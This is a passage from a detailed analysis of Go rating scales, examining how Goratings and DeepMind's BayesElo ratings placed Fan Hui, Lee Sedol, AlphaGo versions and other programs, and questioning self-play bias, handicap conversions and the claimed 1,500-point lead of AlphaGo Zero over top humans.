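| Iyama Yuta | 2540 | 3502 (March 2015) | 962 |

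The average difference is 916 points. The differences vary because the dates don't match and Coulom's program had refitted the curves in between. Iyama still had 2472 points on 4 August, so the shift came between then and November. In his posts from August to October, Coulom announced graphs, national flags and a list of women players, but not the shift, and the reason for it is unknown. It affected no predictions, so he may not have thought it worth mentioning.

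On the July scale, Fan Hui's 2,908 would be about 1,990. In mid-August Coulom said newcomers were assumed to start at 2,000, probably before the scale changed. If so, Fan Hui, DeepMind's anchor, had almost exactly the rating assumed for a newcomer.

The scale has since risen again, by a smaller amount. In late 2015 the list gave Park Yeonghun, another Korean professional, 3448 points for January 2015. The current list gives him 3523 for December 2014, and Park Junghwan's old ratings have gone up by about 80 points. Fan Hui's rating for late 2015 is now about 3012, which is 104 points above the figure DeepMind used. Most of that increase comes from the general rise, since the gap between him and Park Yeonghun has only shrunk from 540 points to 515.

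The evidence for the deficit itself is weak. Goratings now lists 14 games that Fan Hui played before November 2015, of which he won five. In his full record of 25 games, all nine wins are against players rated below 2,920, and he lost all 14 games against players rated above 3,180. Losing every game to those stronger players sets no lower limit on his rating, so his distance from the top depends largely on how accurately Goratings rates the Europeans he beat, who also play few games against leading Asian professionals.

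Fan Hui's ranking jumped early in 2016. In May, longshanks quoted a newspaper article in the thread *Fan Hui*, saying that he had climbed from 600th to 300th in the world in three months while training against AlphaGo. He had won all four of his listed games at the European professional championship in February, but lost his next six games. By May he was back at 521st, and a British 4 dan called the jump a meaningless blip. On the current Goratings curve, his rating changes by three points between August 2015 and April 2016.

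### AlphaGo on the list

Goratings rated AlphaGo alongside human professionals. Go4Go (2015) lists AlphaGo's last formal game against Fan Hui as "AlphaGo Debut Game #5" and shows AlphaGo without a rank. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 and was in the Goratings top three by April. China Daily's *AlphaGo rises to world's No 1 player* (2016) reported that it passed Ke Jie on 18 July to become number one.

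AlphaGo had played no public games since March, but it could still move up the ranking because Whole-History Rating (WHR) recalculates every player's rating whenever new results arrive. Ke Jie's rating falls when he loses, and AlphaGo's rises when Lee Sedol does well against other players.

AlphaGo's number-one position was based on about ten games, five of them against an opponent roughly 600 points below the top players. Taken alone, its 4–1 score against Lee Sedol puts it 241 points ahead of him, with a 95% range from 161 points behind to 916 points ahead. AlphaGo could therefore have been somewhat weaker than Lee or far stronger than any human.

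WHR's penalty on rapid rating changes was also wrong for a program. With the w² inferred from Fan Hui's page, the standard deviation of a player's rating change over the five months between the two matches is a little over 30 points. DeepMind had replaced its program with a stronger version by the second match, but WHR treated both versions as one player who had barely changed. The March results therefore raised the October rating, and the October results lowered the March rating.

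Early in 2017, after the AlphaGo version called Master won its 60 online games, a forum user asked for those games to be added to Go4Go. Coulom replied that he would probably remove programs from Goratings because his model did not fit the way their strength changes. He soon removed AlphaGo and DeepZenGo, a later version of Zen. When asked whether he would develop a model that could handle both people and programs, he said no, because each new version of a program should count as a different player. Fan Hui's page no longer includes his five losses to AlphaGo, so Goratings now contains no link between AlphaGo and human players.

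### Whether the best players have improved

In August 2015 a forum user noticed that the number-one player's rating had been rising over the decades and asked Coulom if this was real. He replied that WHR assumes players make no progress on average, and that newcomers start from a weak prior of 2000. Go4Go has many more games from recent years. If the recent lists include more weak players, that alone could raise the top rating, because the prior keeps newcomers' ratings near 2000 and players who beat them end up higher. Coulom wrote that comparing today's ratings with past ones was "not very meaningful" without opponents of fixed strength, such as an unchanging machine.

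The opposite error is also possible. If every professional became 100 points stronger in the same year, each would win and lose exactly as often as before, and no rating system based only on their games against each other could detect the improvement.

Ratings from different years are hard to compare. Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the leading player of recent years, had 3856 points in May 2024, 212 more than Park Junghwan had in December 2013. At face value, Shin would win 77% of games against the Park of 2013. But Park was still playing in 2024 and had 3672 points that June. Shin's 184-point lead over him doesn't depend on comparing eras, because it comes from games in a single period. How much the best human play had improved since 2013 therefore depends on how Park had changed. If he was as strong as in 2013, the improvement was about 184 points. If age had weakened him by 100 points, it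 was only 84, and if he had become stronger by learning from programs, it was more than 184.

Grading the moves themselves avoids a rating's dependence on opponents. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) used a strong Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It compared the program's estimate of the winning chance after each human move with its estimate after the move the program would have chosen. Professionals' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. New moves also became more common and were more often good.

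This is good evidence that professionals improved, though it doesn't show by how many Elo points. Players now study with programs of the same kind as the one that graded them, and a memorised opening earns high marks even if the player reads the later fighting no better than before. A higher average grade per move also doesn't translate into winning chances at a fixed rate. But this kind of improvement wouldn't show up in Goratings, since everyone has access to the same programs.

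A horizontal line marked "top human" on a chart of Go programs is a simplification, because the top human rating changes over time. The line would sit at 3581 if it used Ke Jie's rating from the late 2015 list, and 275 points higher if it used Shin Jinseo's rating from May 2024. About 80 of those points come from the later rise of the whole scale, and the other 195 come from some mixture of better play, one player's dominance and drift. The line needs a date, and it should come from the same copy of the list as the rating that anchors the programs.

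Goratings overwrites its past ratings, so the ratings it originally published can be hard to find. In *Shin Jinseo* (2019), forum users tried to establish Ke Jie's published rating from July 2017. An archived copy of the site gave 3659, but one user doubted it, and they had no other record to check it against.

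## AlphaGo's 2016 Elo scale

Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo in an internal tournament between programs at DeepMind. They fitted the results with BayesElo and anchored the scale by setting Fan Hui's rating to 2,908. They call this his BayesElo rating, although it came from Goratings, which uses whole-history rating.

### The tournament

Each program had at most five seconds per move. Each ran on a single machine of the same type and used as much of that machine's hardware as it could, except the distributed version of AlphaGo, which ran on many machines at once.

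| Player | CPUs | Graphics processors | Highest KGS rank | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, distributed | 1,202 | 176 | – | 3140 |
| Fan Hui (anchor) | – | – | – | 2908 |
| AlphaGo, single machine | 48 | 8 | – | 2890 |
| Crazy Stone 2015 | 32 | – | 6 dan | 1929 |
| Zen 5 | 8 | – | 6 dan | 1888 |
| Pachi 10.99 | 16 | – | 2 dan | 1298 |
| Fuego | 16 | – | – | 1148 |
| GNU Go 3.8 | 1 | – | 5 kyu | 431 |

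Single-machine AlphaGo won 494 of 495 even games against the other programs, with its one loss to Zen. Such lopsided results give little information about the size of the lead, so the ratings depend on closer games. In some of these, AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone, Zen and Pachi four handicap stones. Others involved versions of AlphaGo with parts removed. The full program combines a policy network, a value network and rollouts, which are fast playouts of a position to the end of the game.

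| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2077 |
| No | Yes | No | 1655 |
| Yes, without any search | No | No | 1517 |
| No | No | Yes | 1457 |

These results also confirm that the paper's Elo formula, printed with base e, should have base 10. Distributed AlphaGo is rated 250 points above the single-machine version, so it should win 81% of their games by the base-10 formula and 65% by the printed one. It won 77%, with a 95% interval of 70% to 82%, which fits only base 10. Balduzzi and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the AlphaGo paper, give the constant as ln(10)/400 instead of 1/400. The missing factor of ln(10) matters for large gaps. AlphaGo's 961-point lead over Crazy Stone means odds of about 250 to one in base 10, but 11 to one by the printed formula.

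### Ten games against Fan Hui

Fan Hui was the only person in the rating pool, and he played only distributed AlphaGo. He lost the five formal games, which had an hour per side plus overtime. He won two of the five informal games, which had only 30-second overtime periods. Silver and colleagues added all ten results to the tournament and ignored the difference in time limits.

AlphaGo's 8–2 score against Fan Hui corresponds to a lead of 241 points, and the BayesElo estimate is 232. The 95% range, calculated by the same method as the paper's own intervals, is from about 10 points behind Fan Hui to 490 ahead. The more cautious exact method, used earlier for the Lee Sedol match, gives a range from 39 behind to 635 ahead. This uncertainty applies to every program's position relative to human players. Even if the gaps between programs were exact, the first range would mean that Crazy Stone could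 be from about 720 to 1,220 points below Fan Hui.

The ratings also depend on which games are counted. Using only the informal games, which AlphaGo won 3–2, would give it a lead of just 70 points and lower every program's rating by about 160. Using only the formal games would give no finite lead without a prior.

Fan Hui also played a different version of AlphaGo than Crazy Stone did. In the mailing-list thread on Silver and colleagues' paper, Hideki Kato of the Zen team estimated that AlphaGo took almost 30 seconds a move under either time limit. It also kept searching during its opponent's turn. If the extra time made it stronger, the five-second version's true lead over Fan Hui was smaller than 232 points, and all the programs are rated too high relative to him.

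It is unclear why Fan Hui did better in the fast games, when people on KGS usually do worse against programs in fast games. It may be chance. If the time limits made no difference, both of his wins would still fall in the same set of five games 44% of the time. Manning, who refereed the match, reports in *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* that Fan Hui wanted longer time limits. AlphaGo's quick replies had left him less time to think during its turns. In the same report, Hajin Lee, a Korean professional who commented on four of the games, thought AlphaGo "seemed stronger than Fan, but I couldn't tell by how much".

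Even games put Franz-Josef Dickhut 191 Elo points above Crazy Stone and Zen, which allows a rough check of DeepMind's scale. By the 2021 European formula, Fan Hui's European rating puts him 413 points above Dickhut, so he would be about 600 points above the two programs. DeepMind's scale puts him 979 points above Crazy Stone and 1,020 above Zen.

Dickhut's eight games leave a range of roughly 300 to 1,000, and DeepMind's figures are at the edge of it. He also played earlier versions of the programs, so any improvement before DeepMind's tournament would make the mismatch worse. One possible explanation is that Elo gaps between programs don't necessarily carry over to games against people, as lightvector warned in *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*.

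### Points per rank

A caption in the paper equates 230 points with one KGS dan, but the paper's own ratings imply a smaller step:

| Programs | Ranks apart | Elo points apart | Points per rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone (6 dan) and Pachi (2 dan) | 4 | 631 | 157.8 |
| Zen (6 dan) and Pachi (2 dan) | 4 | 590 | 147.5 |
| Pachi (2 dan) and GNU Go (5 kyu) | 6 | 867 | 144.5 |

At 230 points per rank, Crazy Stone should have been 920 points above Pachi. The ranks may explain the discrepancy, because they are the highest each program ever reached on KGS, and Silver and colleagues warn that the version there may have differed from the public one. If Crazy Stone was 5 dan on DeepMind's machine, as yoyoma guessed, the first row becomes 210 points per rank, close to the caption's figure. If Pachi was 2 kyu, like one of its KGS accounts, the same row becomes 90 points per rank.

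GNU Go's rating is also uncertain. Every published pairing involves a version of AlphaGo, and most of those versions beat GNU Go almost every time. The rollout-only version won 99% of its games against GNU Go, which taken at face value is a lead of 798 points, but their ratings differ by 1,026. Using 798 would raise GNU Go's rating to 659 and reduce the figure in the last row of the table to about 107 points per rank.

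### What four stones added

The handicap games measure a stone without using KGS ranks. White kept the 7.5-point komi because DeepMind had trained the value network only for that komi, so four stones were worth three free moves. Silver and colleagues rated each program with four stones as a separate player:

| Program | Even games | With four stones | Gain | Gain per free move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
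| Crazy Stone | 1929 | 2526 | 597 | 199 |
| Zen | 1888 | 2413 | 525 | 175 |
| Pachi | 1298 | 1756 | 458 | 153 |

A free move was worth more to the stronger programs, as it is to stronger human players. All three values are below 230, though a free move might be worth that much or more at AlphaGo's level.

AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone in ranks therefore depends on which value one uses:

| Value of one rank | Single machine (961 points) | Distributed (1,211 points) |
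|---|---|---|
| 230, from the caption | 4.2 ranks | 5.3 ranks |
| 199, from Crazy Stone's free moves | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| 175, from Zen's free moves | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| 158, from Crazy Stone and Pachi's ranks | 6.1 | 7.7 |
| 153, from Pachi's free moves | 6.3 | 7.9 |

Added to Crazy Stone's 6 dan, the single-machine lead makes AlphaGo anything from 10 to 12 dan on an extended KGS scale.

The handicap results also give a more direct estimate of AlphaGo's lead. AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone three free moves and won 77% of the games, which corresponds to a remaining lead of 210 points. At 199 points per move, that is worth about one more free move, for a total lead of about four. The same calculation gives a lead of nearly five free moves over Zen, which won only 14% of its four-stone games. These estimates support the smaller leads at the top of the table.

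They could still be too low if AlphaGo plays below its usual standard when it starts far behind. It did not use dynamic komi, and its value network was trained on games without a handicap. BayesElo's settings are a smaller source of uncertainty. Coulom designed the program for chess, where White moves first, and its default settings give White an advantage of about 33 Elo points. Silver and colleagues don't mention changing this, and AlphaGo was White in every handicap game.

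AlphaGo's four-stone handicap games against Crazy Stone imply a lead of 807 Elo points, 597 for the handicap and 210 for the score. In *Go has fallen to computer domination?*, a thread on a chess programming forum, Kai Laskos wrote that these games and AlphaGo's 99.8% score both confirmed a lead of 1,000 points over Crazy Stone. But the 99.8% includes easy wins against much weaker programs.

### How well the ratings fit

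The ratings often predict the tournament's own results badly:

| Pairing | Elo prediction for the first-named | Games it won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo against Crazy Stone with four stones | 89% | 77% | 69–84% |
| AlphaGo against Zen with four stones | 94% | 86% | 77–92% |
| AlphaGo without value network against AlphaGo without rollouts | 80% | 61% | 52–69% |
| AlphaGo without value network against Crazy Stone with four stones | 35% | 53% | 44–61% |
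| Policy network alone against Pachi | 78% | 55% | 47–62% |
| Policy network alone against AlphaGo without policy network | 4% | 48% | 33–65% |

In all six rows of the table, the prediction lies outside the interval, so chance is unlikely to explain the mismatch. I chose these pairings because they fit poorly, and many others match well.

The errors affect conclusions about AlphaGo's design. In the thread on Silver and colleagues' paper, Darren Cook estimated what each part added by subtracting the rating of the version without it from the full version's rating. He got 813 points for the policy network, 713 for rollouts and 474 for the value network, which made rollouts worth 239 points more than the value network. But when the version without rollouts played the version without the value network, one scored 61%, which implies a difference of only 78 points.

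The last row of the table shows the clearest failure of transitivity. AlphaGo without its policy network won 80% of its games against Crazy Stone, and Crazy Stone won 92% against the policy network alone. If the Elo differences added up, AlphaGo without the policy network would have won 98% of its games against the policy network alone, but it won 52%.

The cycle that Tuyls and colleagues found in the same results has weaker support because it is based on few games, as the widths of the published intervals show. The value version beat the policy version 19–8, and the policy version beat Zen 7–0. Zen beat the value version 3–2, so one different result between those two would have broken the cycle.

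AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone also changes with the chain of opponents used to calculate it. Each sum below uses only the percentages from direct games:

| Opponents linking AlphaGo to Crazy Stone | Points for each link | Total lead |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo without value network | 512 + 676 | 1,188 |
| AlphaGo without rollouts | 798 + 182 | 980 |
| Crazy Stone with four stones, then AlphaGo without value network | 210 − 21 + 676 | 865 |
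| Crazy Stone with four stones, then AlphaGo without rollouts | 210 + 346 + 182 | 738 |

Some of the spread is sampling error, because scores near 100% give very imprecise Elo leads. The 676-point lead, for example, comes from a 98% score and has an interval of 478 to 798 points. BayesElo's 961 is a compromise between chains like these. At 230 points per rank, the four totals range from 3.2 to 5.2 ranks.

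The rating pool was also narrow. Aja Huang of DeepMind argued in the mailing-list thread that AlphaGo's success in four-stone handicap games suggested it was much better at tactics than Crazy Stone and Zen. Petr Baudiš, who wrote Pachi, replied that those programs were bad at capturing races and life-and-death problems, so they would fail to punish some of AlphaGo's mistakes. A human player strong at fighting might find those mistakes, and no one could have predicted this from the ratings.

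### The share that came from hardware

Distributed AlphaGo was rated 1,211 Elo points above Crazy Stone, and 250 of those points came from running the same program on more machines. On the day the paper came out, Yamashita asked in Coulom's thread *Game Over* (2016) whether AlphaGo was really 1,200 points stronger than Crazy Stone.

Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo with different amounts of hardware, giving it two seconds per move. Search threads are lines of search that run in parallel.

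| Graphics processors | Search threads | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2181 |
| 2 | 40 | 2738 |
| 4 | 40 | 2850 |
| 8 | 40 | 2890 |
| 64 | 12 | 2937 |
| 112 | 24 | 3079 |
| 176 | 40 | 3140 |
| 280 | 64 | 3168 |

With one graphics processor, AlphaGo was only 252 points above Crazy Stone, or about one rank by the caption's measure. That lead is indirect, since the published results for the one-processor version are all against other AlphaGo versions. Crazy Stone had five seconds a move. A second processor added 557 points to AlphaGo's rating, more than all the later additions combined.

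The 250 points for distributed hardware are also approximate. The distributed version won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, which implies a gap of 210 points. The paper lists that result under both the two-second and the five-second tests, so the speed of those games is unclear. The distributed version with 112 graphics processors also won 64% of its games against the one with 176, although their ratings implied a 41% chance of winning each game.

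The single-machine lead of 961 points includes some hardware too. AlphaGo had eight graphics processors, while Crazy Stone and Zen used none.

### Human ranks on the chart

The paper's main chart has a second axis showing human ranks, from the kyu grades up to amateur 9 dan and then from professional 1 dan to 9 dan. In *DeepMind give AlphaGo strength graph, and it will shock you!*, a forum thread from March 2016, Robert Jasiek called it a mistake to put amateur 9 dan below professional 1 dan. The European Go Database equates professional 1 dan with amateur 7 dan. Laskos, who accepted the Elo ratings, also thought DeepMind had assigned the dan labels carelessly.

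The labels make Fan Hui look stronger than other evidence does. He is 979 points above Crazy Stone, so at 230 points per rank he would be 10.3 dan on KGS. His European rating puts him between 7 and 8 dan. The earlier comparison of KGS and European grades suggested that they differ by one or two ranks, which explains only part of the gap.

The forum thread was about a newer DeepMind graph, which showed a later version of AlphaGo far above the one that had played Fan Hui. The later version had beaten the earlier one while giving it four stones. A British 4 dan doubted that this measured its strength against people and suggested giving Fan Hui four stones instead. The player also calculated that an AlphaGo rated 4000 would have had a 78% chance of beating Lee Sedol, rated 3500, by 5–0, yet it had lost a game. That loss is weak evidence against a 500-point lead, since AlphaGo would drop at least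 one game in about a quarter of such matches. It is stronger evidence against a rating of 4500, which would give AlphaGo less than a 2% chance of losing even one of the five games.

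## The 2017 extension to AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that started from random moves and learned Go only by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated it at 5185 Elo in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, about 2,000 points above the version they called AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten Fan Hui two years earlier. They gave the name AlphaGo Lee to the version that beat Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo Master to the version that won the 60 online games against professionals.

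| Program | Hardware | Elo | Lead over the program above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | – | 3055 | – |
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 graphics processors | 3144 | 89 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 3739 | 595 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4858 | 1,119 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | 4 TPUs | 5185 | 327 |

Each program had five seconds per move. Master used a twelfth as many TPUs (Google's own chips for neural networks) as AlphaGo Lee, so extra hardware cannot explain Master's higher rating.

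### How DeepMind extended the scale

Silver and colleagues kept AlphaGo Fan, Crazy Stone, Pachi and GNU Go at their 2016 ratings. They used BayesElo to rate the newer versions from the results of a tournament among the AlphaGo programs, but don't report how many games it included. AlphaGo Fan was the only fixed program close enough in strength to the newer versions to help rate them. For example, at its rating of 5185, AlphaGo Zero should lose to Crazy Stone about once in 140 million games.

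The paper repeats the misprinted Elo formula from 2016, but one of its captions equates a 200-point gap with a 75% chance of winning, which is consistent with the ordinary Elo scale.

Silver and colleagues also included two matches against people, AlphaGo Fan's against Fan Hui and AlphaGo Lee's against Lee Sedol. They write that without these matches AlphaGo's ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". The Fan Hui games can hardly have reduced this bias. AlphaGo Fan's rating was fixed, so those games could change only Fan Hui's rating, and he had played no other program in the pool.

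Lee Sedol's games could affect AlphaGo Lee's rating only if DeepMind fixed his rating too, and the paper doesn't give a rating for him. Goratings rated him at about 3500. If DeepMind used that figure, his 4–1 loss alone would put AlphaGo Lee at 3741, two points above the published 3739.

This may be a coincidence, because BayesElo counts every game equally, and five games would normally have little influence beside a tournament of several hundred. But if the match did set AlphaGo Lee's rating, the 95% range for that rating would run from about 3340 to 4420, and the ratings of Master and Zero would rise or fall with AlphaGo Lee's.

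### Self-play bias

A program's lead over an earlier version of itself can be much larger than its lead over other opponents. In a Reddit Q&A in October 2017, the paper's lead author, writing as David_Silver, called self-play training "somewhat adversarial" because each iteration looks for an "anti-strategy" against the previous one. If one version misjudges a certain kind of fight and its successor learns to start such fights, the successor will win nearly every game between them, but a person who judges those fights correctly may notice little difference between the two versions.

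Two of DeepMind's charts suggest how large the bias could be. One from 2016 shows the version that beat Lee Sedol at about 4500, with a caution that the ratings came from self-play. The 2017 paper gives the same version 3739. Its lead over AlphaGo Fan shrank from about 1360 points to 595, although some of the change may come from different test games.

Silver and colleagues added no human results for Master or Zero, so all 1,446 points between AlphaGo Lee and Zero come from games between AlphaGo versions. If self-play inflated this gap as much as it apparently inflated AlphaGo Lee's lead in 2016, the corrected gap would be about 630 points and Zero would be rated near 4370.

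That correction is only an illustration, because the bias may differ from pair to pair. Okun, reporting from a 2017 Go summit in Wuzhen, China, wrote that Master's networks learned from games its predecessors had played against themselves. Master could therefore have learned to exploit their particular weaknesses. Zero is less likely to have done so with AlphaGo Lee, because it started from scratch and never trained against it.

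### The published matches

Most of the well-known results were not part of the rating calculation. The table shows what each result implies on its own.

| Result | Games | Lead implied by the score | 95% range | Used for the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | 5 | 241 | −161 to 916 | Yes |
| Three-day Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 | 100 | No finite estimate | 607 or more | No |
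| Forty-day Zero beat Master 89–11 | 100 | 363 | 254 to 490 | No |
| Master beat professionals 60–0 | 60 | No finite estimate | 516 or more | No |

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The first run lasted three days and produced the version that beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. The second run used a larger network and lasted 40 days. Of the two versions, only the second appears in the final ratings, so the 100–0 score doesn't directly support its Elo rating of 5185.

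In *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*, a British 4 dan read the rating of the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero off DeepMind's graphs as about 4350, or 611 points above AlphaGo Lee. With that lead, it would have only a 5% chance of winning 100 games in a row, so its 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee suggests a somewhat larger gap. But the calculation assumes that the games are independent, and a program may repeat the same mistake. David_Silver recalled that before the Lee Sedol match, AlphaGo sometimes suffered from "delusions", misunderstanding a position for many moves. An opponent without that fault could win many games because of it.

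The training graphs are based on games played at 0.4 seconds a move, while each side in the match had two hours plus overtime.

The gap between Zero and Master is the best supported, because Master won 11 of their 100 games. Their listed difference of 327 points predicts 87 wins for Zero, close to the 89 it won, even though the ratings came from games at five seconds per move and the match used two-hour time controls. But both programs used the same network design, training method and search, so their results against each other don't show how either would do against a different kind of opponent.

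The largest gap on the scale is between AlphaGo Lee and Master, and no match between them has been published. Master's lead of 1,119 points means odds of 627 to one. Even in a tournament where they played several hundred games, Master might not lose once, and without a loss the size of its lead depends on BayesElo's prior. The three-day version of Zero is rated roughly halfway between them and would have been a useful intermediate opponent, but Silver and colleagues don't list it among the tournament's players.

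AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for Go, chess and shogi, did not set a new high on the scale. It won 61% of its games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, which corresponds to a lead of 78 Elo points. That puts it at about 4430, more than 400 points below Master.

### Master's 60 wins

Master's online games could have linked the upper part of the scale to human players. They ended in early January 2017, and the team didn't submit the paper until 7 April, according to David_Silver. Silver and colleagues mention the 60–0 score but don't explain why they left it out of the ratings. The games were fast and, as Fortune (2017) noted, unofficial. Master's match against Ke Jie in May came too late for the original submission.

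Including the 60 games would probably have changed little. Suppose the opponents had an average rating of 3500. If Master's true rating was 4858, it had a 98% chance of winning all 60. At 4200, it would still have had a 35% chance. The score can't reliably distinguish between these two ratings, even though they are more than 650 points apart.

On the same assumption, Master's perfect record gives a lower bound of about 4020 for its rating. Adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to the record gives 4210. The games are strong evidence that Master was far better than the professionals it played, but they don't support a figure as precise as 4858.

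### The three-stone claim

In June 2016 a Chinese newspaper reportedly claimed that a new AlphaGo could give the Lee Sedol version a four-stone handicap. In the forum thread *Is AlphaGo already four stones stronger?*, wineandgolover asked other users to check the article. A few days later yoyoma posted a slide from a Google talk, which stated that the current version was stronger but "definitely not four stones".

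DeepMind gave its own figure on 24 May 2017, the day after Ke Jie's first game in Wuzhen. According to Okun, Silver said that AlphaGo Fan could give Crazy Stone or Zen four stones, AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan three, and Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee. He warned that these handicaps do not necessarily apply to games against people.

On Reddit that October, David_Silver clarified that each version had beaten its predecessor while giving it three stones. He added that DeepMind had not trained the networks for handicap games and that AlphaGo was "specially good at defeating weaker versions of itself". He did not think the results could predict handicaps against people "in any meaningful way".

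The three-stone figure is also hard to reconcile with the Elo ratings. The table converts the gaps into stones, using the values from the 2016 paper:

| Points per stone | AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee (595) | AlphaGo Lee to Master (1,119) |
|---|---|---|
| 230, from the KGS dan rank | 2.6 stones | 4.9 stones |
| 199, from Crazy Stone's free moves | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| 175, from Zen's free moves | 3.4 | 6.4 |
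| 153, from Pachi's free moves | 3.9 | 7.3 |

A three-stone difference fits the first rating gap well but not the second. If Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee, each stone would have to be worth 373 points. In *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph*, pookpooi got 366 by reading the ratings off Silver's chart, and thought this might make sense at such a high level. At 230 points per stone, a three-stone advantage would give Master a rating of about 4430.

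The value per free move is higher still. White kept the komi in the 2016 tests, but pookpooi reported that the newer handicap games had none. Three stones without komi are worth two and a half free moves, so the 1,119-point gap comes to 448 points per free move, compared with 238 for the 595-point gap between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee.

DeepMind published no win rates for these handicap games. "Beat it at three stones" could mean a win rate of 55% or 95%. Master might also have won at four stones, in which case each stone would be worth fewer Elo points.

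AlphaGo's style could bias the handicap tests in either direction. Professionals in Wuzhen pointed out that a version receiving three stones may play slackly and let its opponent catch up, which would overstate Master's advantage. But if Master played poorly when starting far behind, the tests would have understated its strength.

### What a stone is worth near perfect play

The mismatch may arise because the 1,119-point gap is too large, or because a stone is worth more Elo points at Master's level, just as it is worth more among strong human players than among weak ones.

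With perfect play, a stone would be worth infinitely many Elo points. Two perfect players with the right komi would always draw, and changing the komi by half a point would decide every game. The stronger player's Elo lead could therefore grow very large while the difference in stones hardly changed.

How fast the value rises depends on how much the final margin varies between equal players. Take a stone as worth 12 points on the board, and assume that margins follow a bell curve:

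| Standard deviation of the margin | Chance of winning with one extra stone | Elo value of the stone |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 78.8% | 228 |
| 10 points | 88.5% | 354 |
| 8 points | 93.3% | 458 |
| 5 points | 99.2% | 833 |

A 2-dan player in *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science* suggested using White's win rate to estimate the effect of small advantages. Many players think the fair komi is 7, so the usual 7.5 would give White an extra half point. Julian Schrittwieser of DeepMind, who answered questions on Reddit alongside David Silver, put White's win rate at about 55%. In AlphaZero's match against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, White's average win rate was 57.6%.

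These percentages allow a rough estimate of a stone's value in Elo points. Under Chinese rules, Black's lead before komi is nearly always an odd number. A seven-point lead would be a draw with a komi of 7 but is a loss for Black with 7.5. If this accounts for all of White's extra wins, about 10% of games in the first case and 15% in the second would end with that lead. The corresponding standard deviations are about 8 and 5 points, which would make a stone worth between 450 and 850 Elo points.

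By this estimate, a three-stone difference could easily be worth 1,119 Elo points. The estimate is weak because nobody has proved that the fair komi is 7, and White may win more often for other reasons. According to one Reddit user, the professional Michael Redmond thought that the komi was right and that AlphaGo played better as White.

DeepMind could have measured the value of a stone directly by having Master play itself with a one-stone handicap. If the side with the extra stone won 90% of the games, the stone would be worth 382 Elo points. If it won 79%, the stone would be worth 230 points, and three stones would be worth too little to explain the listed gap.

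### Was Zero 1,500 points above the best human?

The computer science blog post *Truth From Zero?* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 Elo points above the best human players. *Elo Ratings for Large Tournaments of Software Agents in Asymmetric Games* (Wise, 2021) cites AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5185 as an example of a program rated on the same scale as humans.

At one point after Ke Jie's 2017 match against Master, Goratings ranked Park Junghwan first with 3,670 points and Ke Jie second with 3,621, which put them 1,515 and 1,564 points below Zero. AlphaGo Lee's rating accounts for only 69 points of Zero's lead over Park. The other 1,446 points, or 95%, come from ratings based on games between AlphaGo versions, the part of the scale that has no correction for self-play bias.

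Taken literally, a 1,515-point lead means that Park would win about one game in 6,000 against AlphaGo Zero. This would be hard to confirm with even games, because Zero would need to win about 18,000 in a row for the 95% lower bound on its lead to reach 1,515 points.

The match results do support a large lead. If Master's online opponents had an average rating of 3500, the lower bounds from Master's 60–0 record against them and its 89–11 loss to Zero add up to a rating of about 4270 for Zero, 600 points above Park's. The true lead could be much larger, but even this estimate is based partly on games between two closely related programs.

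Fairbairn converted rating gaps into handicap stones and estimated that the 600 points between Fan Hui and Lee Sedol were worth about three stones. At 200 points per stone, the top program should give the best human eight or nine stones, and he found even half that hard to believe. The 2-dan player thought that perfect play was more than three but fewer than nine stones above top professionals. If either is roughly right, the 1,500-point gap is too large or each stone at that level is worth much more than 200 points.

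Handicap games against professionals would have been an obvious test, but David_Silver wrote that DeepMind had played none because it wanted to focus on even games. The results might have been hard to interpret anyway. The British 4 dan described how Leela Zero crushed the Korean professional Hajin Lee in an even game and again at two stones, then played senseless moves and lost easily at three.

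Another forum user proposed starting an even game and letting the program pass whenever it calculated that it would still probably win. The number of passes would measure the difference in strength, and the program would never start from an unfamiliar handicap position. Bill Spight, another poster, objected that passing gives up much less near the end of the game. The number of passes would therefore probably be higher than the number of handicap stones, and vary more.

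A better test would have used weaker versions of Zero that people could sometimes beat. The network without search was rated 3055, which implies a 70% chance of beating Fan Hui, who was rated 2908. Fan Hui was an author of the paper and helped design its evaluation, so a match should have been easy to arrange. The openings would have had to vary, because the network always chose its most probable move and a person could otherwise have replayed a winning game.

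Versions saved during training would have been even more useful, because they used the full search. The first run took 36 hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee, so somewhat earlier versions should have been about as strong as top professionals. A few dozen games between those versions and professionals would have shown whether a rating of 3600 on DeepMind's scale meant the same as 3600 on Goratings. The games would not have confirmed ratings above that level, but a large mismatch would have cast doubt on them. Silver and colleagues report no games between any version of Zero and a person.

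## Self-play ratings of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo

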